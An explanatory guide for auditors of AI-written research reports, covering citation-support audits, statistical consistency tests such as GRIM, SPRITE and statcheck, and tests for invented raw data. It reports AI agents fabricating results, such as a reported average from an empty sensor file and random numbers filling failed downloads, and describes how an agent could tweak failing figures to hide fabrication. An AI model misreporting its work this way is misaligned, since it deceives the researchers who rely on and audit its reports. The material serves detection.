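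When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Another possible cause is that longer reports contain more sentences that share a citation.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found large differences between systems. In August 2025, 79.1% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode supported the statement they were cited for, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Their paper gives two figures for Gemini's research agent, 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

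Other audits found fewer problems. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters had journalists grade four assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses, with rates of 72% for Gemini and below 25% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. The EBU figures are percentages of whole responses, and "sourcing problems" is a broader category than unsupported claims.

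Many of these failure rates are higher than the 16.9% for medical authors, but the graders used different standards, and newer models may do better. A fair comparison would need the same people to grade human and AI reports on the same subjects.

An unsupported citation also doesn't show that the model invented the claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them on. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source it had used.

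Errors were rarer when an agent handled only one document. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries of several pages at once. An auditor short of time should therefore start with sentences that combine several sources.

### Where automated graders disagree with people

Most of these audits used a language model to grade the citations because reading every source would take too long. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their grader with people on 100 tasks and found a correlation of 0.62. Hirsch and colleagues' grader matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences.

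Disagreements occur mostly in the harder cases. Leung and colleagues had six models judge whether sources supported 624 claims, and a person reviewed the results. The models disagreed among themselves on 115 claims, and on those, individual models matched the person's decision only 43% to 67% of the time. If the person agreed with all the unanimous decisions, each model matched the person's decision on roughly 89% to 94% of the full set. However, an auditor most needs help with the disputed claims.

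The choice of grader can also change the main result. Goo and colleagues ran five graders on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. They compared three of the graders on 300 cited sentences, and when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

On a separate set of 208 claims labelled by people, the most lenient grader accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. An auditor can't use these error rates to correct the results for the AI-written answers. At those rates, the strictest grader would have flagged at least 75% of any set of citations, but it flagged no more than about 18% of those in the answers, probably because the AI-written sentences were easier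 to match with their sources.

Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from examples that people have labelled. The grader gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. They take n citations known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of unsupported citations that the auditor is willing to miss. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the program flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported citations, provided that the new ones resemble the examples.

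A threshold set with easy examples, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper, caught only 37% of a harder set labelled by people. Real misquotations are likely to be closer to the harder set, because the source is often on the right topic but doesn't support the particular claim.

An auditor can use a grader to sort the citations but should personally read the sources behind the main conclusions. Hosseini and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, similarly distinguish references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't.

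Reading the cited sources won't reveal what the report left out. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citing sentences from existing papers with the ones models wrote when asked to fill in the same passages. The models presented the cited work as support more often than the original sentences did, and contrasted it with other claims less often. A model's report may therefore cite every source accurately and still make the evidence look more settled than it is, so the auditor also needs to search for studies that disagree.

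## Recomputing the reported statistics

A report's own results need separate checks from its citations. Several of these checks need only the printed numbers, because statistics from the same data constrain one another. For example, a mean limits what the total can be, and a test statistic determines its p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect).

### GRIM

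GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported mean is possible for a given number of whole-number answers. If 27 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the total is also a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 27.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) illustrates the test with a made-up study of whether drinking Kool-Aid makes people believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean for the 27 people who drank plain water was 3.87. Since 3.87 × 27 = 104.49, their whole-number answers would have to add up to 104 or 105. But 104/27 rounds to 3.85 and 105/27 to 3.89, so a mean of 3.87 is impossible. The reported mean of 5.19 for the 28 Kool-Aid drinkers is also impossible, because 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 to 5.21.

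More generally, if a paper reports a mean M to D decimal places for N people, the total must lie between

N(M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) and N(M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ).

When responses are whole numbers, a reported mean is inconsistent with the sample size if no whole number falls within the range of totals that could produce that mean after rounding. For a mean of 3.87 and 27 people, the range runs from 104.355 to 104.625, which contains no whole number, so the mean is inconsistent.

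The test works best in small groups. A mean with two decimals can end in 100 ways, but dividing whole numbers by a group size of N gives only N different fractions. About (100 − N)/100 of the endings are therefore impossible, which is 73% for 27 people, 25% for 75 and none for 100. The test can still detect errors in larger groups when a paper contains several wrong means. With 75 people per group, six randomly mistyped means would all pass only about 18% of the time.

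Percentages can be checked at larger sample sizes, because a percentage with one decimal place is a proportion with three. Brown and Heathers leave readers to show that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, which is true because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. The same calculation works for a classifier's accuracy, the percentage of test items it gets right. On a 500-item test, each item is worth 0.2 points, so an accuracy of 94.3% can't come from a single run. It could be an average over three runs, so the auditor has to find out how many runs went into the figure.

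### Where GRIM raises false alarms

Many questionnaires average several items for each person. If there are L items, the overall mean is a whole number divided by NL, and the share of impossible endings, as scrutiny's *GRIM* (a guide to a free package for the statistical language R) gives it, is

P = max(0, (10ᴰ − NL)/10ᴰ).

21 people answering three items can't have a mean of 3.77, because 237/63 rounds to 3.76 and 238/63 to 3.78. With 25 people and five items, there are 125 responses, so every two-decimal mean is possible.

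An auditor who mistakes a score combining several ratings for a single rating can flag genuine means as impossible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over studies by Wisman and Shrira, who reported that men could smell women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk treated each score as one rating and found impossible means. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and some of the means became possible with the correct denominator.

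Age causes similar trouble, since a paper may record it in whole years or calculate it from dates of birth. A missing final zero can also matter. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal, but 3.40 is not.

Exact halves are also a problem because they can be rounded up or down. The fraction 13/8 is 1.625, which most people round to 1.63, but R's rounding function gives 1.62. Brown and Heathers accept either. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* is stricter, and classes two means reported by a trial with 40 patients per group, 5.67 and 5.77, as borderline failures. But totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, so both means would pass under Brown and Heathers' rule. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values, but these two means alone would have been a poor reason to distrust it.

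Sometimes a paper gives only the total number of participants. In one example from scrutiny, 40 people were split between two groups with means of 4.71 and 5.3. Two groups of 20 can't produce both means, but groups of 17 and 23 can. The auditor should try uneven splits before calling a mean impossible.

### GRIMMER and DEBIT

GRIMMER extends GRIM to the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. If the answers are whole numbers, the sum of their squares, Q, is also a whole number. With S as the total of the answers,

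SD² = (Q − S²/N)/(N − 1).

Suppose ten people give whole-number answers with a mean of 3.40, so their answers add up to 34. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the sum of the squared answers must also be even. If that sum is 130, the SD is 1.26, and if it is 132, the SD is 1.35. An SD of 1.30 is therefore impossible, even though the mean is possible.

The version of the GRIMMER test in scrutiny's *GRIMMER* runs GRIM on the mean before it tests the standard deviation (SD). GRIMMER also loses power as samples grow. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, add that it is unreliable for samples of fewer than five people and can pass an SD that is impossible given the limits of the scale.

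DEBIT, which *Statistical inconsistency* lists among the same family of checks, is for yes/no data coded as 1 and 0. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the share of yes answers, p, determines the SD:

SD = √(p(1 − p)N/(N − 1)).

If 12 of 40 people said yes, the SD must be 0.46.

### SPRITE

A mean and an SD can both be possible and still imply very strange data. SPRITE reconstructs datasets that would give the reported figures, so that an auditor can look at their shape. Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, describe how it works:

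1. The user enters the mean, SD, sample size, and lowest and highest possible values.
2. The program generates a random set of values with the right mean, whatever its SD.
3. It picks two values, raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The mean stays the same, and the SD moves towards the target.
4. It repeats this until the SD matches the reported one or it reaches a set number of attempts.
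5. It can start again to find other solutions, which it plots as bar charts.

For instance, if five values have a mean of 4 and an SD of 1.58, the program might start with 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, which has an SD of zero. Changing one pair at a time gives 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 (SD 0.71), then 2, 4, 4, 4, 6 (SD 1.41), and finally 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which has the right SD.

Heathers and colleagues used SPRITE on a study from Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which claimed that children ate more carrots when the carrots had an attractive name. The 45 children in the control group took an average of 19.4 carrots, with an SD of 19.9. The paper gave only one decimal, so GRIM and GRIMMER could not check these figures. SPRITE found no solution unless at least one child took 41 or more carrots, and with 41 as the maximum, almost every child had to take either 41 or none. Higher maximums gave less extreme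 patterns but required some children to take even more.

According to a later correction, the carrots were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, which made the amounts believable. The correction also changed the group sizes and every mean in the table, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. SPRITE had revealed a real problem with the description, but the reconstructed data alone couldn't show whether the error concerned the children, the carrots or the numbers.

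Comparing a paper's text with its tables can reveal impossible results without any software. Another paper from the laboratory listed men's average rating of steak as a comfort food as 3.2 out of 5 in a table, but reported in the text that 77% of men rated it 4 or 5. Even if all of those men chose 4 and the rest chose 1, the average would be about 3.3.

If SPRITE fails to find a solution, one may still exist, because the program doesn't try every combination. The R package unsum includes CLOSURE, a slower method that lists every solution. For 130 people with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, CLOSURE finds 5,359 possible sets of answers. On average, about half the answers in a set are 1 and more than a third are 5. That would be plausible for a question that sharply divides people, but odd for most others.

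### statcheck

Suppose a psychology paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .02". The t-value compares a difference with its uncertainty, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value. Here, the probability of a t-value at least 2.20 from zero in either direction is about .036, so the reported .02 looks wrong.

statcheck automates this calculation. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, call a mismatch an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if it changes whether the result is significant at the .05 level. A reported p-value of .20 in this example would be a gross inconsistency.

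The .02 could be correct if the test was one-tailed. A one-tailed test looks for an effect in only one direction, which halves the p-value to .018. statcheck accepts this if the article contains a term such as "one-tailed". It also allows for rounding. For t(28) = 2.0, the p-value is .055, but the unrounded t-value could have been as high as 2.05, which gives .0498. A paper that reports "p < .05" for this result therefore passes.

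The program can't detect when authors have adjusted p-values because they ran several tests, so it wrongly flags some of those. It also found only 67.5% of the results that other researchers had extracted by hand from 49 articles. Most of the results it missed were in tables or had an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, showed that statcheck can miss a result because of a semicolon in place of a comma, and can mistake unfamiliar statistics for chi-square tests. Böschen cites a sensitivity (the share of errors caught) of 52%, while *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies that put it above 83%. The lower figure probably counts errors in results that statcheck failed to read as missed.

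Few machine-learning reports use APA style, so statcheck will find little in them. The auditor can still recompute any statistic that follows from other numbers in the report. For example, the F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and R is recall (the share of correct items that are flagged). A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80 give an F1 of 0.85, so a reported F1 of 0.91 would be wrong. This check does not work if each score is an average over several classes.

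### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance. The paper's first table usually compares the groups' age, weight and similar characteristics before treatment, when any differences should be due to chance. If someone calculates a p-value for each row, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 mean the groups differ more than chance would explain, and too many near 1 mean they are suspiciously alike.

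The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test that combines these p-values to measure how improbable the whole table is. With five independent rows, the chance that every p-value exceeds 0.9 is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

The most disputed assumption is independence. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so two groups that happen to match on weight will probably have similar blood pressure too. Five related rows may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Some trials also balance their groups deliberately, for example by putting equal numbers of smokers in each, which makes them more alike than chance would. Heavily rounded means can appear identical, and skewed measurements such as time in hospital can distort the p-values. Mislabeling a standard error as an SD makes the spread look too small, which can make an ordinary difference look impossible.

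Even so, the test has helped to expose major frauds. Heathers and colleagues call Carlisle's 2012 analysis instrumental in confirming fraud by Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthetist with more than 180 retracted papers. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later analysis of 5,087 trials, a strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. A comparison by author highlighted Fujii and two others with several retractions, Boldt and Reuben. The evidence is stronger when one author's trials repeatedly look improbable, because an innocent explanation is less likely to account for many tables than for one.

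### Why most hits are honest errors

Brown and Heathers looked through 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. They could apply GRIM to 71 of them, and 36 of those (51%) had at least one inconsistent mean. They requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and could check nine.

All nine papers contained real reporting errors, mostly with ordinary causes. Several gave a sample size that included people with missing answers or people the authors had excluded. In one, an Excel formula selected the wrong cells and treated the mean and SD of one group as data from another. Two papers needed extensive corrections. In one case, Brown and Heathers had also misread a multi-item scale and flagged correct means. These nine may understate how often misconduct causes such errors, since authors with something to hide would be less likely to share their data.

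Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles, and it could read results in 16,695 of them. About half of those contained an inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. The rates for individual p-values were much lower, 9.7% and 1.4% according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, because an article with many results has more chances to contain a mistake.

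Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that authors reported as significant. This could happen without fraud, because authors may look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

A cluster of errors is more worrying than an isolated one. Crone and Green report that investigators found at least 150 inconsistencies in four papers from Wansink's laboratory, and that journals eventually retracted 15 of its studies.

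Comparing an impossible mean with its test statistic can also help identify typing errors. If a researcher types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the t-value will still reflect the correct mean, because the software calculated it from the data. An impossible mean that fits its t-value exactly is therefore harder to dismiss as a typing error. In the Kool-Aid example, the t-value of 3.56 fits the two impossible means exactly, because Brown and Heathers created the example by moving each mean 0.40 points to make a nonsignificant difference significant, then calculated a new t-value.

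### How well these checks detect fraud

*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar articles. Each check could use only the articles that reported the statistics it needed.

| Measure | Retracted articles | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
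| Mean and SD pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| p-values with a minor error in statcheck | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with an error that changed significance | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Median effect size (difference between groups, in SDs) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely separated the two groups, and statcheck found fewer errors in the fraudulent articles. Crone suggests that fraudsters may take more care over their reporting. A simpler possibility is that many of them invent the data and then analyse it with ordinary software, which calculates correct means and p-values from the invented answers. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, made up or altered data for 55 publications, in some cases inventing whole datasets.

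Only effect sizes clearly differed between the retracted articles and their comparison articles, and comparing effect sizes requires a set of similar studies. When Crone tested each retracted article separately, 19 of 36 had significantly larger effects than their comparison articles.

The GRIM results are uncertain because Crone had to estimate group sizes for the many articles that didn't report them, by dividing the total sample evenly. Crone thinks this may have hidden some errors. But when groups are small, a correct mean usually fails if it is tested against the wrong group size, so the estimates should have produced more failures. They don't easily explain why only 11 of 103 articles failed, compared with about half of those Brown and Heathers tested.

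### What to expect from a model's numbers

No published study seems to have run GRIM, GRIMMER, SPRITE or statcheck on a collection of model-written reports and measured how many fabrications they catch. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that the designers of such tools did not have fully model-written papers in mind. We therefore have to infer how well the tools work on these papers from how the model produced each number.

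The checks are most likely to catch fabrication when a model writes invented results directly into its text. For example, if it reported means for three groups of 27 people and the two decimals were effectively random, at least one mean would fail GRIM 98% of the time.

The real rate is probably lower. A capable model may work out a possible total before it writes the mean, and many invented studies will have samples too large for GRIM. GRIM also can't check averages of readings that aren't whole numbers, so it could not have caught the average vibration that Claude reported from an empty sensor file.

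Mo and colleagues warn that GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck cannot detect plausible fake data with correctly computed statistics, the kind a simulation script normally produces. *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability* describes a dataset that its authors made with ChatGPT for a mock master's thesis. The dataset seemed internally consistent, but several variables had somewhat unrealistic distributions. An auditor could look for these in the individual rows.

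A careless simulation may still fail, for example if a script draws answers to a five-point question from a continuous distribution and doesn't round them. The averages would then often be impossible for whole-number answers. Carlisle's test is unlikely to help with simulated trials, because a script that draws both groups from the same distribution produces the same kind of chance differences as real randomization. A model that writes a baseline table directly might make the groups too similar, but this also seems to be untested.

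Numbers copied from another run usually pass as well, since consistency checks test only whether the reported numbers agree with each other, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note. One exception is a number that doesn't fit its new setting. For example, an accuracy of 94.3% is possible on a test of 1,000 items, but the percentage check will catch it if the agent reports it for a single run on 500 items.

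An agent that can run code could also apply these checks to its own draft and change any number that fails. Correcting the number from the data improves the report, but picking the nearest possible value removes the only sign of the problem that an auditor could have found in the text. Auditors should therefore ask for the data and the script behind the main results even when all the arithmetic is correct.

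## Testing raw data for signs of invention

An auditor with the raw data can run many more tests than the printed results allow. A trial report typically gives averages for about five baseline measurements. In an audit by John Carlisle, who developed the baseline-table test, the median trial spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Someone who invents that many values has to get the digits, the dates and the relations between columns right, and mistakes in these seldom show in the averages.

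### Carlisle's audit of trial spreadsheets

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 trials that *Anaesthesia* received from February 2017 to March 2020. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought false data had left it fatally flawed.

| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of individual patients supplied | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
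| No spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

"False" is broader here than "fabricated". It covers copied data, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as trials with fabricated data, but Carlisle also called trials "zombie" if he thought incompetent authors had ruined them.

The 153 trials were not a random sample. At first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. In early 2019 the journal began requesting them for every trial from seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and Japan. Of the 137 spreadsheets from this later period, 59 (43%) contained false data, so the early focus on suspicious trials doesn't explain the high rate. But the rate may not hold for other countries or journals, and the judgments were one person's opinion.

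Carlisle had much less to examine in the trials without spreadsheets, so the 2% doesn't mean that they were sounder. Baseline tables would not have revealed most of the problems, because the baseline test gave a p-value above .01 in 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

Many of his checks need only a spreadsheet program. He coloured cells by value to make repeats visible, plotted each column in its original order and sorted the rows in different ways. In one 536-row file, from a trial the journal had already published, he found the copied segments only after sorting by age, height and weight. In another, he missed repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then said that a medical student had made up the data.

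A long repeated sequence of values is unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose a column has 100 rows and 20 equally common values. The probability that two particular runs of six values match is 1/20⁶, or one in 64 million. The column contains 4,465 pairs of such runs, so the chance of any match is about one in 14,000. This calculation doesn't apply if someone sorted the column or filled gaps by repeating the previous value.

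Comparing several files from one source can also reveal copying. Carlisle found three trials by the same authors that shared some participants, with details such as age or height changed. He noticed this only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023) turned checks of this type into a standard list for trials in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*. According to *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a fertility meta-analysis that used the tool, 18 of the tool's 31 items concern individual data. These items cover features such as unusual patterns, correlations and the order in which patients joined each group.

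### The last-digit test

When a machine counts several thousand cells, nobody can control whether the total ends in 3 or 8. Over many counts, each digit should therefore appear in last place about equally often. People who make up numbers usually favour some digits over others.

Suppose a file contains 200 such counts. Each digit should end about 20 of them, but 7 and 8 each end 40 and the other eight digits end 15 each. The chi-square statistic compares each observed count O with the expected count E:

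χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E = 2 × (40 − 20)²/20 + 8 × (15 − 20)²/20 = 40 + 10 = 50.

There are 9 degrees of freedom, because the tenth count follows from the other nine. A chi-square above 27.9 would occur by chance about once in 1,000 samples (p = .001), and one of 50 or more about once in nine million. Chance is a very poor explanation for these digits, but rounding or a faulty instrument could still have produced them.

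The threshold should be strict because an auditor will usually test many columns. The median spreadsheet in Carlisle's audit had 49. If all 49 were genuine, independent and suitable for the test, a threshold of .05 would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive. At .001, the chance falls to about 5%.

*Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data* (Pitt and Hill, 2013) applies the test to data from a radiation-biology laboratory where one researcher's results had raised concerns. It compares his notebooks with those of nine colleagues who followed the same or similar procedures.

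| Check | Suspect researcher | Nine colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits of machine counts, χ² | 456.4 (5,155 counts) | 16.0 (2,942 counts) |
| Last digits of colony counts, χ² | 200.7 (3,501 counts) | 1.65 (1,814 counts) |
| Machine counts with two equal final digits (10% expected) | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| Sets of three colony counts that include their own average | 690 of 1,343 (51%) | 109 of 572 (19%) |

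The last row comes from a check designed for this experiment. Researchers grew cells in three dishes and used the average colony count. Someone who wants a particular average can write it down as one of the three counts, then put the other two about equally far above and below it. Using a probability model, Pitt and Hill expected about 220 such sets from the suspect researcher and 108 from his colleagues. They concluded that his data were not genuine.

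The comparison with colleagues' counts makes this case much stronger than a chi-square test alone would. If the machine had been biased towards certain digits, those counts should have shown the same pattern. An auditor of a model's report could make a similar comparison with genuine data from the same type of instrument.

### When digits should be uneven

Pitt and Hill recommend checking that the last digits of genuine data should be uniform before running the test. An auditor can check this with a probability model of the measurement, a simulation or undisputed data of the same type.

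Many genuine columns would fail a test that expects all ten final digits to be equally common. Nurses often round blood pressure to the nearest 10, and people tend to report their weight in multiples of 5. A sensor that measures in steps of 0.5 can produce only two final digits, and answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can produce only five. Spreadsheet software can also cause false positives by storing 3.40 as 3.4, which changes the final digit from 0 to 4, so the auditor should restore the original number of decimals before testing.

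Benford's law, which predicts more small first digits than large ones, applies to only some datasets. It works best for positive amounts that range over several powers of ten and have no natural minimum or maximum, such as invoice totals or town populations. Adult heights in centimetres nearly all start with 1, so a genuine list would fail the test badly. Ages and exam scores also cover too narrow a range.

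Even where Benford's law applies, a fabricator may know the law and invent values that fit it, so passing a Benford test is only weak evidence that data are real. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) developed tests for customs declarations by traders who do this. They say their results can't prove fabrication, only show where closer inspection is needed.

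### Data that researchers invented on request

Known fraud cases can't show how often these tests work. In *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2016) planned to check the tests directly by having researchers invent data and then trying to distinguish it from genuine data. They left Benford's law out of their overall measure because they expected it to be of little use.

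*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* describes the two studies that followed. In the first, psychologists made up averages and standard deviations for a well-known effect, in which people's estimates of a quantity move towards a number they have just seen. The research team paid them $30 each, offered another $50 for the results that were hardest to detect, and compared the made-up results with genuine ones from 36 sites.

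The second study used raw data. Digit tests did no better than chance, while tests of effect sizes, variances and relations between variables did fairly well or better. The study used only a few dozen datasets, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

This is consistent with Pitt and Hill's result. They had thousands of handwritten numbers from one person, and a single invented dataset provides much less data for a digit test.

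### Two early studies of GPT-4 data

In 2023 a team led by Giuseppe Giannaccare, an eye surgeon at the University of Cagliari, asked GPT-4 to invent data for a trial of two types of corneal transplant. The dataset had 160 men and 140 women and showed better results for one operation. A real trial had found similar results for both operations, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024).

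*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, to examine the data with his colleague Zewen Lu. They found that many patients' first names did not match their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements taken before surgery were unrelated to those taken afterwards.

Another researcher, Wjst, reported more problems with the same dataset in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* Some operations took place at weekends, an unusual number of patients were aged 17, and no values were missing. Unlike Wilkinson and Lu, however, he didn't expect a strong correlation between vision before and after surgery. He noted that a genuine clinical dataset would help with the comparison. Without one, it is hard to tell whose expectation was right.

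The dates are easier to judge. If a program picks days at random, about two in seven operations (29%) will fall on a weekend, or 86 out of 300. Few hospitals schedule that much planned surgery at weekends, though the auditor should check whether the patients were emergencies and which days count as the weekend in that country. A lack of missing values is weaker evidence because authors often remove incomplete records before sharing a file.

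In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of checks on 12 datasets from GPT-4o. The data failed 103 of 304 tests (34%). The failures included 12 for mismatches between names and gender, 12 for weekend visits, 12 for very weak correlations (below 0.1), nine for miscalculated ages and seven for repetitive last digits.

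The 12 datasets made after the team knew the results of these checks failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four passed as authentic. Genuine data would fail about 5% of significance tests at the .05 level by chance. Some of the checks were of other types, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but an auditor could not have rejected these datasets just by counting failures.

Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an auditor shouldn't expect the same flaws.

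### Relations that are too strong

Experiments from 2026 test narrower questions. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, answer survey questions as 2,000 people from 20 European countries. The models received each person's background and a few real examples, then wrote the answers directly rather than using code to generate them.

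In the models' data, correlations between answers were too strong. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the average size, ignoring the sign, was 0.19 in the real survey. It was about 0.36 for both Qwen and Llama when they answered for one person at a time. When they answered for ten people in one response, it rose to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama.

The likely reason is that each new row depends on the rows the model has already written. Robinson tested this by giving the models nine completed health records and asking for a tenth. The nine records always contained the same values, but in some versions people who were heavy for their height sat for many hours, and in others they sat for few. Across many repetitions, the correlation in Qwen's new records changed from 0.96 in the first case to −0.67 in the second.

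An auditor should therefore look for correlations that are missing or too strong. Robinson's models had real examples to follow, so a model that invents a whole survey without any could produce different errors.

### Data drawn by code

An agent that can run code often generates data with a short script instead of writing the rows itself. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that when a download failed, Earth-science agents used random-number generators to fill variables whose names suggested model output. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes agents that hit errors and then produced files with made-up values in the required format.

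Data generated by a script usually pass digit tests. A script might draw blood pressures from a bell curve with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 15, then round them to whole numbers. Because the curve is wide compared with a span of ten, the last digits will be almost perfectly uniform. Genuine readings may be less uniform because nurses round them, so perfectly even digits are suspicious in readings that nurses reportedly took by hand.

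Relations between columns are harder to fake, since a simple script draws each column separately. Two unrelated columns with 300 rows will have a correlation between about −0.11 and 0.11 in 95% of samples. If similar studies find a correlation of 0.5, a genuine sample of that size should usually give a value between 0.41 and 0.58. A result of 0.02 would need an explanation, such as a trial that admitted only patients within a very narrow range of values on one of the measures.

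Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for records of 6,166 surgical patients and compared these with real records from a hospital in Seoul. The first request described the columns but gave no statistics. Every row was complete, and the body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was always correct. But half of the invented patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones, and half had received a transfusion, compared with 5%.

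The values in the numerical columns were probably spread evenly across their ranges too. Ages ran from 18 to 89 and averaged 53.5, the exact midpoint. The averages for height, weight and length of operation were also close to the midpoints of their ranges. BMI ranged from 11.4, the value for someone 199 cm tall who weighs 45 kg, to 66.2, the value for someone 150 cm tall who weighs 149 kg. The model had apparently combined extreme heights and weights without matching them to realistic body proportions.

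In their second request, Barr and colleagues supplied the real averages, spreads and percentages. This time 12 of the 13 columns did not differ significantly from the hospital's data, though one of the 12 was just the case number. Only BMI differed significantly, averaging 23.60 instead of 23.32.

BMI was also the only column that depended on two others. If height and weight are drawn independently with the averages and spreads in the invented data, the average BMI is about 23.6. The spread of BMI should also be too wide, because independent draws produce too many tall, light people and short, heavy ones. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 for the invented patients and 3.6 for the real ones. An auditor who tested the columns one at a time would have missed most of this evidence.

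Columns of data can also agree too well. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had GPT-5.2 write a script to simulate measurements of a short circuit. The resistance in each row should equal voltage divided by current. The typical discrepancy was 0.006 ohms in the real experiment but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the simulated data, which is the computer's rounding error. Exact agreement shows that someone calculated one column from the others. This is normal in many genuine files, but it contradicts any claim to have measured all three quantities separately.

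### Which tests still have force

*Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on AI and genomics, argues that checks for copied blocks, impossible digits and overly clean data struggle against AI fabrication. This is probably right about digit tests on data from a random-number generator, but it is too pessimistic about checks on the relations between columns, at least when a simple script made the data. A file with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, and a specialist will know roughly how many should be related. A script can include some of these relations, so reasonable correlations are only weak evidence that data are real.

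Checking data against outside facts also still works when the data came from a random-number generator, because the generator has no access to those facts. An auditor can compare dates with a calendar, outdoor temperatures with public weather records, and the number of decimals with the instrument's resolution. A mismatch is easier to explain to the report's author than an unusual chi-square.

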